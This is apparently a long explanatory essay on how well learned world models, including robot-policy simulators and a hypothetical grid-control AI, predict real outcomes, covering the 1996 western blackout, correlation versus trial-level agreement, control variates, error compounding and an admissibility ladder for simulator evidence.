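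Participants in a separate series of workshops are considering whether virtual tests could become an optional alternative to physical ones across the UN's vehicle rules. The United Kingdom and the European Commission have proposed using the approach in Regulation 185. After a workshop this autumn, the participants still had not settled the definitions, the levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty and safety margins, or assessors' qualifications, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car industry therefore does not yet have a finished scale that a grid regulator could copy. The participants proposed another workshop for January.

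### The grid that was stable in simulation

Grid engineers learned a lesson about validation from the blackout of 10 August 1996 in western North America. On that hot afternoon, the Pacific Northwest was sending a great deal of power south to California. Several high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, and then generators at McNary Dam on the Columbia River began to shut down. The power flowing between north and south started to swing about once every four seconds, and the swings grew. In little more than a minute they split the grid into four islands, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

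In *Model validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC system outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) ran the recorded sequence of failures through the standard planning model for the region covered by the WSCC, the council that coordinated the western grid. In the simulation, the swings died away and the grid stayed together. To reproduce the outage, they had to change several parts of the model. Among other things, it misrepresented customers' motors and a long direct-current line to southern California, and assumed that many power plants would respond to frequency changes when they did not.

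A small error can be enough to turn a blackout into a stable grid. The size of each swing relative to the one before is approximately:

e^(−2πζ)

Here ζ is the damping ratio, which measures how quickly the grid absorbs a disturbance. If ζ is 0.03, each swing is 17 percent smaller than the last and the disturbance soon disappears. If ζ is −0.01, each swing is about 6 percent larger, and the swings double in size in roughly 44 seconds. These values are illustrative, but they show why a model can predict ordinary flows well and still mispredict stability.

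Another problem is that the grid AI predicts the grid's state only every five minutes, so swings like those of 1996 could begin and break up the grid between two predictions. The AI might have learned to recognise the conditions that lead to such a breakup if its records included examples, but comparing its predicted flows with readings taken five minutes apart would not show whether it had.

After the blackout, the WSCC required the owners of larger generators to test them and to supply models that agreed with the tests. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes rules for the grid, later made validation mandatory across the continent. Its standards MOD-026 and MOD-027 cover the models of generators' voltage and speed controls, and MOD-033 covers the model of the whole grid. The first version of MOD-033 required planners to simulate a real disturbance and compare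 the result with recordings at least once every 24 months, or to use the next disturbance if none had occurred in that time. Planners write their own guidelines for how large a difference is unacceptable, much as European car manufacturers choose and justify their own thresholds.

Kosterev and colleagues adjusted the model until it matched the recordings from August 1996, which made those recordings calibration data. Engineers needed new disturbances to test the repaired model, so in May 2001 they shut down large generators while the grid's automatic rebalancing was off and measured how the other plants reacted. The plants responded much less than the existing models predicted, as Pereira, Undrill and colleagues (2003) explain in *A New Thermal Governor Modeling Approach in the WECC*. The engineers built a new model of the plants' speed controls and checked it against other large disturbances.

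### Situations nobody has observed

All these rules assume that someone has observed, or could observe, the situations in which the model will be used. This is usually reasonable. Engineers can bend an implant on a bench, drive a car at a dummy, or measure a patient's glucose in a clinic. Even the 2001 grid tests were possible because the operators could choose a disturbance they were confident the grid would survive.

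The duty engineer can't safely validate the model by opening the line in high wind, because that would mean taking the risk that the rollouts are supposed to assess. The operating records are less useful than their size suggests. Ten years of records cover about 87,600 hours. If the line was open for 40 of them, a model that is always right with the line in service and always wrong with it open would still have an overall accuracy of 99.95 percent.

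The European Commission comes closest to addressing this by requiring manufacturers to choose enough validation scenarios that the simulation "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". The aim is sensible, but the Commission does not explain how to show that a simulation meets it. An engineer with a physics model can at least argue that agreement at a flow of 100 megawatts is some evidence about a flow of 300, because the same laws govern both. Even this argument has limits, as the planners of 1996 discovered when their equations for individual lines were fine but there were errors elsewhere. With a trained network, the engineer has no equations to carry over from one situation to the next.

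V&V 40 accounts for missing observations by grading how relevant the validation tests are to the model's context of use. If the tests and the intended use do not overlap, the evidence gets a low grade, and a high-risk model needs a high one. The low grade shows that evidence is missing, but V&V 40 gives the engineer no substitute for it.

The best available approach is probably to validate the prediction in pieces. The ten-minute trial suggested earlier could show where the power goes when the line opens. Records from every line in the region could show how often equipment fails in strong wind, and bench tests could show when protection relays trip. The developers could compare the network's predictions with each of these, even though the network has no separate parts. Failing any one comparison would give the engineer a good reason to refuse. Even if the network passes them all, the engineer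 still doesn't know how the pieces interact in a storm, when lines may fail within seconds of one another and the relays respond to flows that no trial has produced.

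## How well learned world models predict real outcomes

Much of the direct evidence about learned world models comes from tabletop robots, because a robot arm that drops an object does no harm and can try again a minute later. Grid operators can't cause a blackout to test a world model's prediction. In the robot studies, researchers run a policy on a real robot, run the same policy inside a world model, and compare the success rates.

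The policies are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and output arm movements. A simulated trial is a rollout that starts from a photograph of a real scene and continues as generated video, which the policy receives in place of camera images. When the rollout ends, a person or a vision-language model (an AI model that answers questions about images) judges from the video whether the robot did the task.

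### Five comparisons with real robots

Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGym*, ran policies made for real robots in a video model that needs only one starting photograph per trial. They report that success rates in the model "highly correlate" with real ones, and that different versions and sizes of a policy rank in the same order in both. One part of their test has 17 tasks with ten starting photographs each. According to *World-Gymnast* (2026), a project that trains robots in the same simulator, a vision-language model judges each rollout five times and the majority verdict is used. The real success rates come from other researchers' previously published trials. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes a rerun of this part of the test, in which each point in the correlation is one policy's success rate on one task. Each point averages over ten scenes,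 so the correlation doesn't show whether the simulation was right about any one of them.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The team adapted Veo 2, a general video generator, to follow a robot's movements, and used it to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The test had five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions misspelled or in another language. People judged success from eight-second videos. The team also ran more than 1,600 real trials across all its experiments. The simulation ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones.

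The team then edited the starting photographs to include a coloured cloth as a new background, a soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. The simulation predicted that soft toys would affect the best policy least, the new background more, and the unfamiliar object most. The results of the real trials largely matched this prediction.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes a world model good at predicting real outcomes. Its benchmark, WMBench, has 2,989 paired recordings of eight tasks. About half show people steering the robot, and the rest show versions of a policy called GigaBrain succeeding and failing. Over 100 teams in a public competition submitted 324,000 short simulated segments, which make up roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments each. Three people scored each episode from 0 to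 3. Episodes that end the same way as the real trial get 2 or 3, and the others get 0 or 1. In both groups, the better-looking episodes get the higher score.

The other two groups used RoboArena, a benchmark of real trials with one type of robot arm in many different places. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated these trials with a fast video model and judged the results automatically. The video company Runway did much the same with its model, GWM-Robotics, but used human judges, as Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*.

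Most of these groups measure agreement with the Pearson correlation, *r*, between the policies' real and simulated success rates. If *r* is 1, plotting one rate against the other puts the policies on a rising straight line. Some groups also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, they find the others that the simulation puts in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any of them. The MMRV is the average of these differences across all policies, so it is 0 when the simulation puts every policy in the right order.

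| World model | Policies | Trials | Judge | Agreement with real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGym | 3 in the 17-task test | 170 rollouts per policy | GPT-4o | "Highly" correlated, order preserved |
| Veo | 8 | 80 scenes and instructions per policy | People | Accurate ranking; *r* = 0.86 and MMRV 0.06 for one policy across scene changes |
| GigaWorld-1 | Versions of one policy | 2,989 real recordings, 324,000 simulated segments | People, and a vision-language model trained on their scores | Closer to real success rates than three competition entries |
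| RoboWorld | 8 | 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds | GPT-4o | *r* = 0.989 |
| GWM-Robotics | 8 | 1,450 rollouts | About ten people per rollout | *r* = 0.95, MMRV 0.033 |

These are good results, but each correlation is based on few data points. With eight policies and an *r* of 0.95, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 0.99. A high *r* is also easier to get when the policies differ a lot in performance. Runway's graders correctly identified the best and worst policies and made their mistakes among the six in between.

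The MMRV is an average, so Runway is too generous when it describes its MMRV as a negligible worst-case error for any pair of policies. With eight policies, the MMRV could be 0.033 even if one pair were in the wrong order with a real difference of 13 points out of 100.

Learned world models are attractive mainly because they are fast. RoboWorld generates 15.3 frames per second, and its rerun of the RoboArena benchmark took 100 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation of another policy in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work, with someone resetting the scene each time. Runway's model generates rollouts of up to 30 seconds in real time. A developer can test every new version of a policy in a world model and save the real robot for the most promising ones.

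### Errors in the success rates themselves

The Veo simulation predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved, in both the ordinary and the edited scenes. Ma and colleagues found the opposite in the competition entries, which often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even when the robot's actions were poor. GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real rates. Even so, they list the "optimistic bias" of video models about failures that depend on contact as a problem still to solve. (Their headline improvement of 14.9 percent is in an average of six measures of video quality, so it doesn't mean 14.9 percent fewer wrong predictions of success.)

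An engineer therefore can't correct for the error by always adding or subtracting a few points. The direction of the error may also depend on the action. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an earlier version of the WorldGym work, compared a world model with a conventional software simulator. The world model underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones, but it ranked the policies correctly. The comparison didn't include a real robot, so it is only a hint about real outcomes. If the same pattern held on a grid, the model's predictions would be most optimistic for the lines that operators rarely open.

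Several of these groups report that their models have trouble predicting what happens when the robot touches something. In RoboWorld's videos, the scene is usually stable until contact, and then the object may fall apart or turn into something unrecognisable. In one of the Veo videos, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one. Quevedo and colleagues also describe realistic interaction with objects as the hard part. These errors matter because a task's success usually depends on contact, and contact is also how a robot arm injures people.

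Jeon and colleagues partly avoid the problem by scoring policies from 0 to 5. If the robot reaches the right object and the object then disintegrates, the policy still gets 3 points. This partial credit is fair because the simulator caused the failure, but the score doesn't measure what would have happened next. When they counted only complete successes, *r* fell from 0.989 to 0.901.

Automatic judges add their own errors. In a check of about 100 RoboWorld rollouts, GPT-4o's scores were about one point higher than people's, and it sometimes reported success in videos where almost nothing had moved. The earlier WorldGym work found that GPT-4o very rarely scored a failure as a success, but that test used videos from real robots and a software simulator. A judge that does well on real footage may do worse on generated footage, where objects can change shape or vanish.

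Ma and colleagues trained a judge on human scores, and it gave exactly the same score as people for 87.8 percent of more than 5,000 videos and came within one point for 99.2 percent. But a one-point difference can mean that the judge and people disagreed about whether the outcome was right, because a wrong outcome scores 1 and a right one scores 2.

The study also tested which automatic measures of video quality correlate with human scores. Models that scored well on two measures of visual stability tended to get lower human scores. A model can score well on background stability by generating a still picture and ignoring the robot's actions. Measures of visual fidelity did best, with an average correlation of 0.78, but part of that correlation arises because the human score itself depends partly on how good the video looks.

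### The search for unsafe behaviour

Task success is different from safety, and of these five groups only the Gemini Robotics Team used its world model to look for harm. The team generated scenes containing a hazard, such as a sharp object or a person's hand, and paired each with an ambiguous instruction. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept only the scenes in which the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction. The team then ran its best policy in the simulated scenes.

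In one rollout, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot's gripper touched a human hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

This is the most encouraging result for using rehearsal to test safety, because the simulation found real flaws in a real policy without anyone putting a hand near the robot. However, the team gives examples but no rates. It doesn't report how many predicted harms failed to occur with the props, or how many real harms the simulation would have missed. To measure the misses, the team would also have to rebuild a large sample of the scenes in which the simulated robot behaved well and test the real robot in them.

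To simulate places where few people could test a real robot, Jeon and colleagues edited ordinary photographs to look like a nuclear facility, a mine tunnel, an operating room and five other settings, then ran the same policies there in their model. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, which comes from real trials in ordinary places. They take this as a sign that the method could support safe evaluation before deployment, but there were no real trials in the edited settings. The result shows that the simulated ranking hardly changed with the scenery. The real ranking might not change either, or the model might not represent what makes a mine difficult for a robot.

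### Ranking policies and clearing one action

Chen and colleagues say their study tests ranking "rather than absolute success-rate prediction". They reasonably argue that ranking matters most when a developer has to choose between policies. But the duty engineer has to decide whether an action is safe enough to take, and even the lowest-risk action on a list can be too dangerous.

A perfect ranking is compatible with any error in scale. Suppose three grid controllers would cause blackouts at these rates:

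| Controller | Real rate of blackouts per line opening | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.01% |
| B | 2% | 0.02% |
| C | 4% | 0.04% |

The correlation between the columns is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0. Yet the model underestimates every risk by a factor of 100, and an engineer who accepts any risk below 0.1 percent would approve all three controllers.

A simulator can match a robot's real success rate without predicting which trials will fail. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 percent of trials both in the simulator and in reality, but within each scene the simulated outcomes are unrelated to the real ones. A simulated and a real trial from the same scene will then have the same outcome 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) by chance. After a successful rollout, the probability that the real robot fails is still 20 percent. This simulator is useful for estimating the robot's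 average performance, but it provides no further information about whether the next movement is safe.

High agreement may also not carry over to new policies. The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

Predictions of rare harm are even harder to check, because real trials contain so few cases to compare. Robots fail at tabletop tasks often enough that 80 trials contain plenty of failures. But if a policy injured someone once in 10,000 trials, 1,600 real trials would have an 85 percent chance of containing no injury, and the results would probably not show how well the simulator predicts injuries. A plain success score could also miss harm that does occur. If the robot knocks a cup off the table while putting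 the banana in the bowl, the judge may well record a success. Ma and colleagues note that WMBench doesn't cover safety-critical autonomy.

The tabletop studies still matter for the grid because they show that a learned model can capture enough of how the world responds to actions to be useful for comparing policies. But in those studies failures were frequent, trials were short, and there were many real recordings of the same kind of action. The duty engineer has none of these advantages.

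### What good prediction is worth in real trials

Statisticians can use an imperfect simulator without having to trust it. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a robot fails and runs 100 real trials. The developer also simulates one rollout from each trial's starting scene and 10,000 more from other scenes of the same kind. The robot fails in 20 of the real trials. The simulator predicts failure in 25 of those 100 scenes, including all 20 where the robot really failed. In the 10,000 extra rollouts, it predicts failure in 22 percent. The 100 scenes were probably a little harder than usual, so the robot's true failure rate is probably below 20 percent.

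A method called control variates turns this reasoning into a correction:

estimate = *y* − *c*(*s* − *S*)

Here *y* is the real failure rate, *s* is the simulated failure rate in the same scenes, and *S* is the simulated failure rate in the extra rollouts. The weight *c* determines how far the developer lets the simulator move the estimate. The best weight is:

*c* = ρσ_*y*/σ_*s*

The two σ's are the standard deviations of single real and simulated outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of the same trial. In the example, ρ is about 0.87 and *c* is 0.8, so the estimate is 20 − 0.8 × (25 − 22), or 17.6 percent.

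The benefit is a more precise estimate. Its variance measures how much it would change from one repetition of the whole exercise to the next. With *n* real trials, and enough extra rollouts to make *S* practically exact, the variance is:

(σ_*y*² − 2*c*ρσ_*y*σ_*s* + *c*²σ_*s*²)/*n*

With the best weight, this becomes:

σ_*y*²(1 − ρ²)/*n*

Without the simulator, the variance would be σ_*y*²/*n*. The rollouts multiply it by 1 − ρ², so *n* real trials give the same precision as *n*/(1 − ρ²) real trials without the simulator. In the example, ρ² is 0.75, so 100 real trials give the same precision as about 400, and the standard error falls from 4 percentage points to about 2.

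| Trial-by-trial correlation ρ | Variance that remains | 100 real trials do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 5,025 |

A mediocre simulator adds little evidence. With 100 real trials and a ρ of 0.5, which many people would consider a respectable correlation, unlimited rollouts add the equivalent of only 33 more real trials. Extra rollouts also stop helping much fairly soon. At a ρ of 0.9, the first 10,000 raise the 100 real trials to the equivalent of about 505, and no number of additional rollouts could raise that above 526.

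Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a similar method on a real robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital copy of each for a physics-based simulator. Their first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. They compared real and simulated scores for 60 objects at a time, averaging each object's score over five starting positions, and then added as many as 700 more simulated objects.

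The correlation between the paired scores was 0.72. Adding the simulator's results narrowed the 90 percent confidence interval for the policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.160. Getting an equally narrow interval from real trials alone would have required about a third more trials, so the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25 percent. For a second, more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was a little over 20 percent.

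The formula would have predicted larger savings. It puts the share of real trials saved at ρ², which is 52 percent for the first policy and 35 percent for the second. The results differ partly because Badithela and colleagues used intervals that keep their stated confidence even with few trials, which makes the intervals wider. They also fixed the weight *c* at 1 instead of estimating the best value. In an experiment where one simulator stood in for the real world, they found that intervals from control variates could miss the true value more often as the number of simulations grew. A developer who uses the formula with few real trials should therefore treat its estimate as a best case.

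They also simulated up to 50,000 extra trials for the second policy by reusing objects. The interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000. Its remaining width came from the differences between real and simulated results in the 60 paired trials, so only more real trials or a better simulator could have narrowed it.

All of this work used a physics simulator. Badithela and colleagues suggest measuring the same paired correlation for video world models, which can set up a new scene from a photograph or description much faster.

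### Which correlation counts

The ρ in these calculations is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes across trials of a single policy, which differs from the correlation in the robot studies' headlines. RoboWorld's *r* of 0.989 compares eight averages, one for each policy. Putting it into the formula would imply that 100 real trials, combined with simulation, are as informative as about 4,600 real trials alone, and nothing in the study supports that. Suppose three policies succeed 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time, both in the simulator and in reality, but the simulator doesn't predict which trials will fail. Then *r* across the policies is 1, but ρ within each policy is 0, so the rollouts don't reduce the number of real trials needed.

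The Gemini Robotics Team and Runway both started their simulations from the same scenes as real trials, so they should be able to calculate ρ, the trial-by-trial figure, but they report only the agreement between averages. Publishing ρ as well would take little extra work and would give a safety engineer much more information.

ρ also depends on which trials are included, even for the same simulator. Badithela and colleagues got their ρ of 0.59 by starting objects from four positions, one of which was harder than the rest. When they left out the hard position and kept the same policy, robot and simulator, ρ fell to about −0.05, and using the simulator did not reduce the number of real trials needed. Apparently the simulator's results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but barely predicted which of the easy trials would fail. That is a bad sign for safety decisions, since most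 proposals that reach an engineer will look easy.

For rare events, ρ may be impossible to estimate. Suppose 100 real trials include one failure. If the simulator predicted that failure and no other, the estimated ρ is 1. If it predicted one failure but in the wrong trial, the estimate is about −0.01. A single event therefore determines whether the simulator appears perfect or useless. If none of the real trials failed, the real outcomes don't vary, so the correlation is undefined.

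The duty engineer is in this last position. Suppose operators have opened similar lines 100 times without a blackout, and the rollouts matching those openings, like the 10,000 for tonight, also showed none. Then *y*, *s* and *S* are all zero, and so is the correction. By the rule of three, the 100 real openings put an upper limit of about 3 percent on the risk of a blackout for openings of that kind. The 10,000 rollouts do not lower that limit unless the engineer has another reason to believe the model would have shown a blackout if one were likely.

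The engineer could estimate a useful ρ for a quantity that varies with each opening, such as the peak flow on the neighbouring line afterwards. If the model predicted those peaks with a ρ of 0.9, the operator could estimate the average peak from 20 real openings about as precisely as from 105 without the model. The engineer would then know more about how heavily the neighbouring line is usually loaded, but not whether it would trip in the storm and cause other lines to trip.

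## Actions the training data do not cover

Operators have measured the flow on the neighbouring line many thousands of times, but they have rarely seen what happens after someone opens this line in a storm. The world model still predicts the result, in the same format as its predictions for ordinary conditions. Oefinger and colleagues use the term "action-coverage gap" for the lack of evidence about a model's predictions for actions that were rare or absent in its training data.

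Suppose a driving model is trained on recordings of careful drivers. The recordings contain millions of examples of cars keeping to their lane and almost none of a sharp swerve at 100 km/h. To simulate that swerve, the model has to extrapolate from gentle steering. Nothing in the recordings shows whether the tyres would grip, so the prediction is a guess even if the video looks realistic.

The guess can also make an unsafe action look safe. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) found that driving models trained only on good driving tend to generate safe futures even for unsafe commands. The model Vista, for example, did not follow a command to steer off the road. A developer who used such a model to test a bad driving policy would get rollouts that look safe, because the simulated car would not carry out the policy's unsafe commands.

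Statisticians call the general problem off-policy evaluation, which means using records of one way of acting to estimate the results of another. It works only where the two ways of acting overlap.

### Why high-stakes actions are rare

People avoid dangerous actions, so few records of them exist. Drastic actions also tend to become necessary only in rare conditions. When operators do take a risky step, they usually pick a moment when they expect it to go well.

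This last habit makes the records misleading as well as sparse. If all four past openings were in calm weather, as in the earlier example, a model in which wind makes no difference fits the records as well as one in which it does. Neither training nor testing on those records can show which model is right.

Robot models have a similar bias because they learn mostly from successful demonstrations. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of such models, the instruction specified that the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of it lifting the carton cleanly. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias by altering successful demonstrations to make them fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. On 484 altered sequences confirmed in a simulator to fail, a model fine-tuned on the standard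 data predicted success about 80 percent of the time. It was no better than chance at telling failed sequences from successful ones.

Developers can partly fill the gap by collecting examples of the missing actions somewhere safe. After Xu and colleagues added spoiled demonstrations and their true outcomes to the training data, the share of failures that the model predicted as successes fell to between 30 and 43 percent in four training runs. Spoiled copies of successful demonstrations helped the model distinguish success from failure far more than the same number of ordinary failures did, probably because each copy and its original start from the same point but contain different actions.

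In one of these runs, the repair also raised the share of successful sequences that the model wrongly predicted to fail, from 31 to 38 percent. Nor did it work on every kind of task. On a set of longer tasks, the model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5 percent of the failures, because it predicted failure for nearly every sequence, including 99 percent of the successes.

Yang and colleagues used a similar remedy for driving. They added 88,000 clips from a driving simulator to about four million clips of real driving. In some of the simulated clips, a simulated driver chose its steering and speed at random. The resulting model followed commands more closely, even on real roads. For hazardous commands, people preferred its videos to those of other models, both for realism and for following the commanded path, but the researchers did not compare the videos with what a real car does under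 those commands.

The grid AI's developers could do the same with a conventional power-flow simulator by opening every line in every kind of simulated weather. This would be well worth doing, but the predictions for storms would then depend on the simulator's assumptions. A clean rollout would therefore no longer be independent of a power-flow study that makes the same assumptions.

### How errors add up over a rollout

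A model that makes small errors at each step can be badly wrong over twelve hours, because each prediction is the starting point for the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still describes this as a way locally accurate models can fail, especially where conditions can change abruptly.

The possible damage has a limit that anyone can calculate. The total-variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Suppose that, from every state, the model's distribution for the next step is within a distance ε of the real one. Now imagine the model and the real grid running side by side from the same state. It is possible to link their random draws so that they reach the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The chance that they have not parted after *H* steps is then at least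 (1 − ε)ᴴ. Until they part, whatever happens in one also happens in the other, so the probability of any event over the *H* steps can be off by at most:

1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ *H* × ε

*On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) proves both limits, the tighter one under a mild technical assumption. With an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, *H* × ε is 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this limit rules nothing out, and a model could predict no blackouts for a grid that is certain to have one. The tighter limit is 0.63, which is hardly more useful.

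For the grid's 144 steps, the tighter limit is 13 percentage points, the same gap left by the 87 percent guarantee in the earlier discussion of proofs. An error that large is possible in practice. Suppose the model gives a blackout no chance at any step, and the real chance is one in a thousand per step. The model is off by 0.001 at each step, and all 10,000 rollouts end without a blackout, but the real grid has a 13 percent chance of one within the twelve hours. Because a blackout ends the sequence, a later error in the other direction cannot cancel it out.

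The rule of three put an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the model's own blackout probability. For the possible error to be that small too, ε would have to be about two in a million. Even if any wrong step would be obvious when it occurred and the steps were independent, establishing this by the rule of three would take about 1.44 million correctly predicted steps with the line open, or nearly 14 years of five-minute readings. Matching the statistical strength of the 10,000 rollouts with real evidence would thus take as many real steps as there were simulated steps in the rollouts.

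If the records contain only 40 hours with the line open, they provide 480 steps. Even if the model predicted every one correctly, ε could still be as high as 0.6 percent, and the error over twelve hours could reach 59 percentage points.

### When errors grow more slowly

These limits are worst cases, and the error can be smaller in some systems. *Coupling and Decoupling to bound an approximating Markov Chain* (Johndrow and Mattingly, 2017) covers systems in which the effect of past states fades. If the next-step distributions from any two states overlap by at least *a*, the error in the probability of being in a given state is at most ε/*a*, however long the simulation runs. With an ε of 0.001 and an *a* of 0.1, that limit is 1 percentage point. Electricity demand may be a little like this, since a wrong prediction for 2 p.m. matters less by the next morning.

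This doesn't help much with blackouts, because the engineer wants to know whether one happens at any time in the twelve hours, and that depends on the whole path. For such questions, Johndrow and Mattingly's limit is ε multiplied by the expected number of steps until the event occurs or the simulation ends, so it grows with the horizon again.

The size of an error, such as the number of megawatts by which a predicted flow is wrong, follows a similar pattern. Let *L* be the most by which one step can multiply the difference between two states. If each step also adds a new error of up to ε, the total after *H* steps is at most:

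ε(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᴴ⁻¹)

With a new error of 1 megawatt per step, the limits are:

| *L* | After one hour (12 steps) | After twelve hours (144 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 MW | 10 MW |
| 1 | 12 MW | 144 MW |
| 1.02 | 13 MW | 816 MW |

After an hour, an engineer could barely distinguish the last two cases. A model that has passed many one-hour tests may therefore be useless over a twelve-hour period.

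Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, tested whether developers can train a model to be forgiving in this way. They penalised models whose predictions several steps ahead drifted from what they would have predicted with fresh observations. They then measured the factor by which the distance between two states grew over 20 steps. On videos of moving digits, the factor fell from about 5 to about 1, and the prediction error halved. The factor stayed well above 1 on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging a pendulum, in which the model had to predict the effects of actions, as the grid model does. A low factor also doesn't help if the individual steps are wrong. For example, a model whose rollouts always settle back into a calm, familiar grid would have a very low factor.

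*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) derives a bound on the error in a policy's predicted total reward. The bound accounts for the action-coverage gap directly, getting looser as the policy departs from the one that collected the data. Operators have had the line open about 0.05 percent of the time, while the AI proposes to open it with probability 1. The total-variation distance between these two policies is 0.9995 out of a possible 1, so the bound is too loose to use.

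A model can be accurate even when the limit on its error is loose, because real errors are often much smaller than the worst case. In the same work, a model of a simulated hopping robot stayed reasonably accurate for 200 steps, although 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. But engineers can only find out whether their model's errors are small by checking its predictions, and they have almost no openings to check them against.

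According to *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), if the planner scores a rollout by adding up the predicted penalties, the error in the total can grow with the square of the number of steps, because each later penalty depends on a less accurate state.

### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of proof for a world model that developers use to test a policy. They adapted the idea from the accreditation of conventional simulators and from safety standards for road vehicles. A model must satisfy each level before reaching the next. The right-hand column applies the levels to the grid.

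| Level | What the developers have to show | Possible equivalent for the grid AI |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | Rollouts look realistic and stay coherent | Predicted flows and voltages resemble real ones |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different rollouts | Opening the line changes the predicted flows |
| L2: envelope-declared | Predictions match reality within stated conditions and a stated horizon, and the system detects and refuses requests outside them | The model is good for two hours in winds up to 50 km/h, and the system refuses to simulate the storm |
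| L3: failure-attributable | When something goes wrong at or beyond the limits, the developers can tell whether the simulator or the policy was at fault | Engineers can tell a bad switching plan from a bad prediction |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the limits, good results in simulation go with good results in reality | Openings that the model predicted to be safe were safe on the real grid |

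Results from a model at L0 or L1 support no claim about the real world. Results begin to have some validity at L2, but they count as evidence for a safety case only at L4. Results from outside the model's stated limits never count, even if the model is at the top level. If the grid AI had reached L2 with the limits in the table, the duty engineer would have received a refusal instead of 10,000 clean rollouts.

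To test the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues took 400 clips of real driving, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, and had Vista and a newer model, Epona, continue each clip with a given manoeuvre. A separate neural network then estimated from the generated video what the car had done. They measured visual quality with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares statistical features of generated and real videos.

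| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of rollouts with the commanded manoeuvre (chance: 0.125) | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Share of rollouts ending within 3 metres of the commanded endpoint | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Time within tolerance | 1.6 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

Visual quality was therefore a poor guide to which model followed commands. The comparison covered only two models, which differ in design, training data and size, so it cannot show how often such a reversal occurs or what causes it.

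Both models passed L1, which seems a low bar because Oefinger and colleagues only required them to do significantly better than chance. Epona still performed the wrong manoeuvre in 46 percent of the rollouts, and a simulator that opened the wrong line that often would be useless to a grid engineer. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping, even though Epona was nearly perfect on curves and at constant speed.

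The tolerance is also generous. A model stayed within it as long as the generated path was no more than 1.8 metres, half the width of an American traffic lane, from the commanded one on average over the 400 clips. Many individual clips must have exceeded that distance before the average did.

The test did not reach the levels at which a verdict counts as evidence. Even the L2 time limits come from comparing the generated path with the command rather than with the movement of a real car. Oefinger and colleagues did not test whether either model could recognise and refuse unfamiliar inputs, and they had no evidence for L3 or L4. They attribute this to missing data and methods, which more computing power would not supply.

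They are also unsure about the ladder. They derived its levels from first principles and by analogy with conventional simulators, and say it remains to be tested whether the levels are sufficient together, distinct and in the right order.

Both doubts have some basis. The order looks questionable because some projects, including WorldGym, have compared simulated and real success rates, which is evidence for L4, without first building a system that refuses unfamiliar inputs. L4 may also be insufficient because it requires a correlation between simulated and real results, and the three grid controllers in the earlier example had a perfect correlation even though the model underestimated every risk by a factor of 100. A version of L4 for single actions would also need to test the size of the predicted risk.

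### Ensemble disagreement

L2 depends on detecting when a request falls outside the envelope. Oefinger and colleagues suggest, among other tools, an ensemble, which is a set of models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. The models should give similar predictions where the data are plentiful and different ones where the data are thin, because there each model has to extrapolate. A system could refuse any request on which the models disagree too much.

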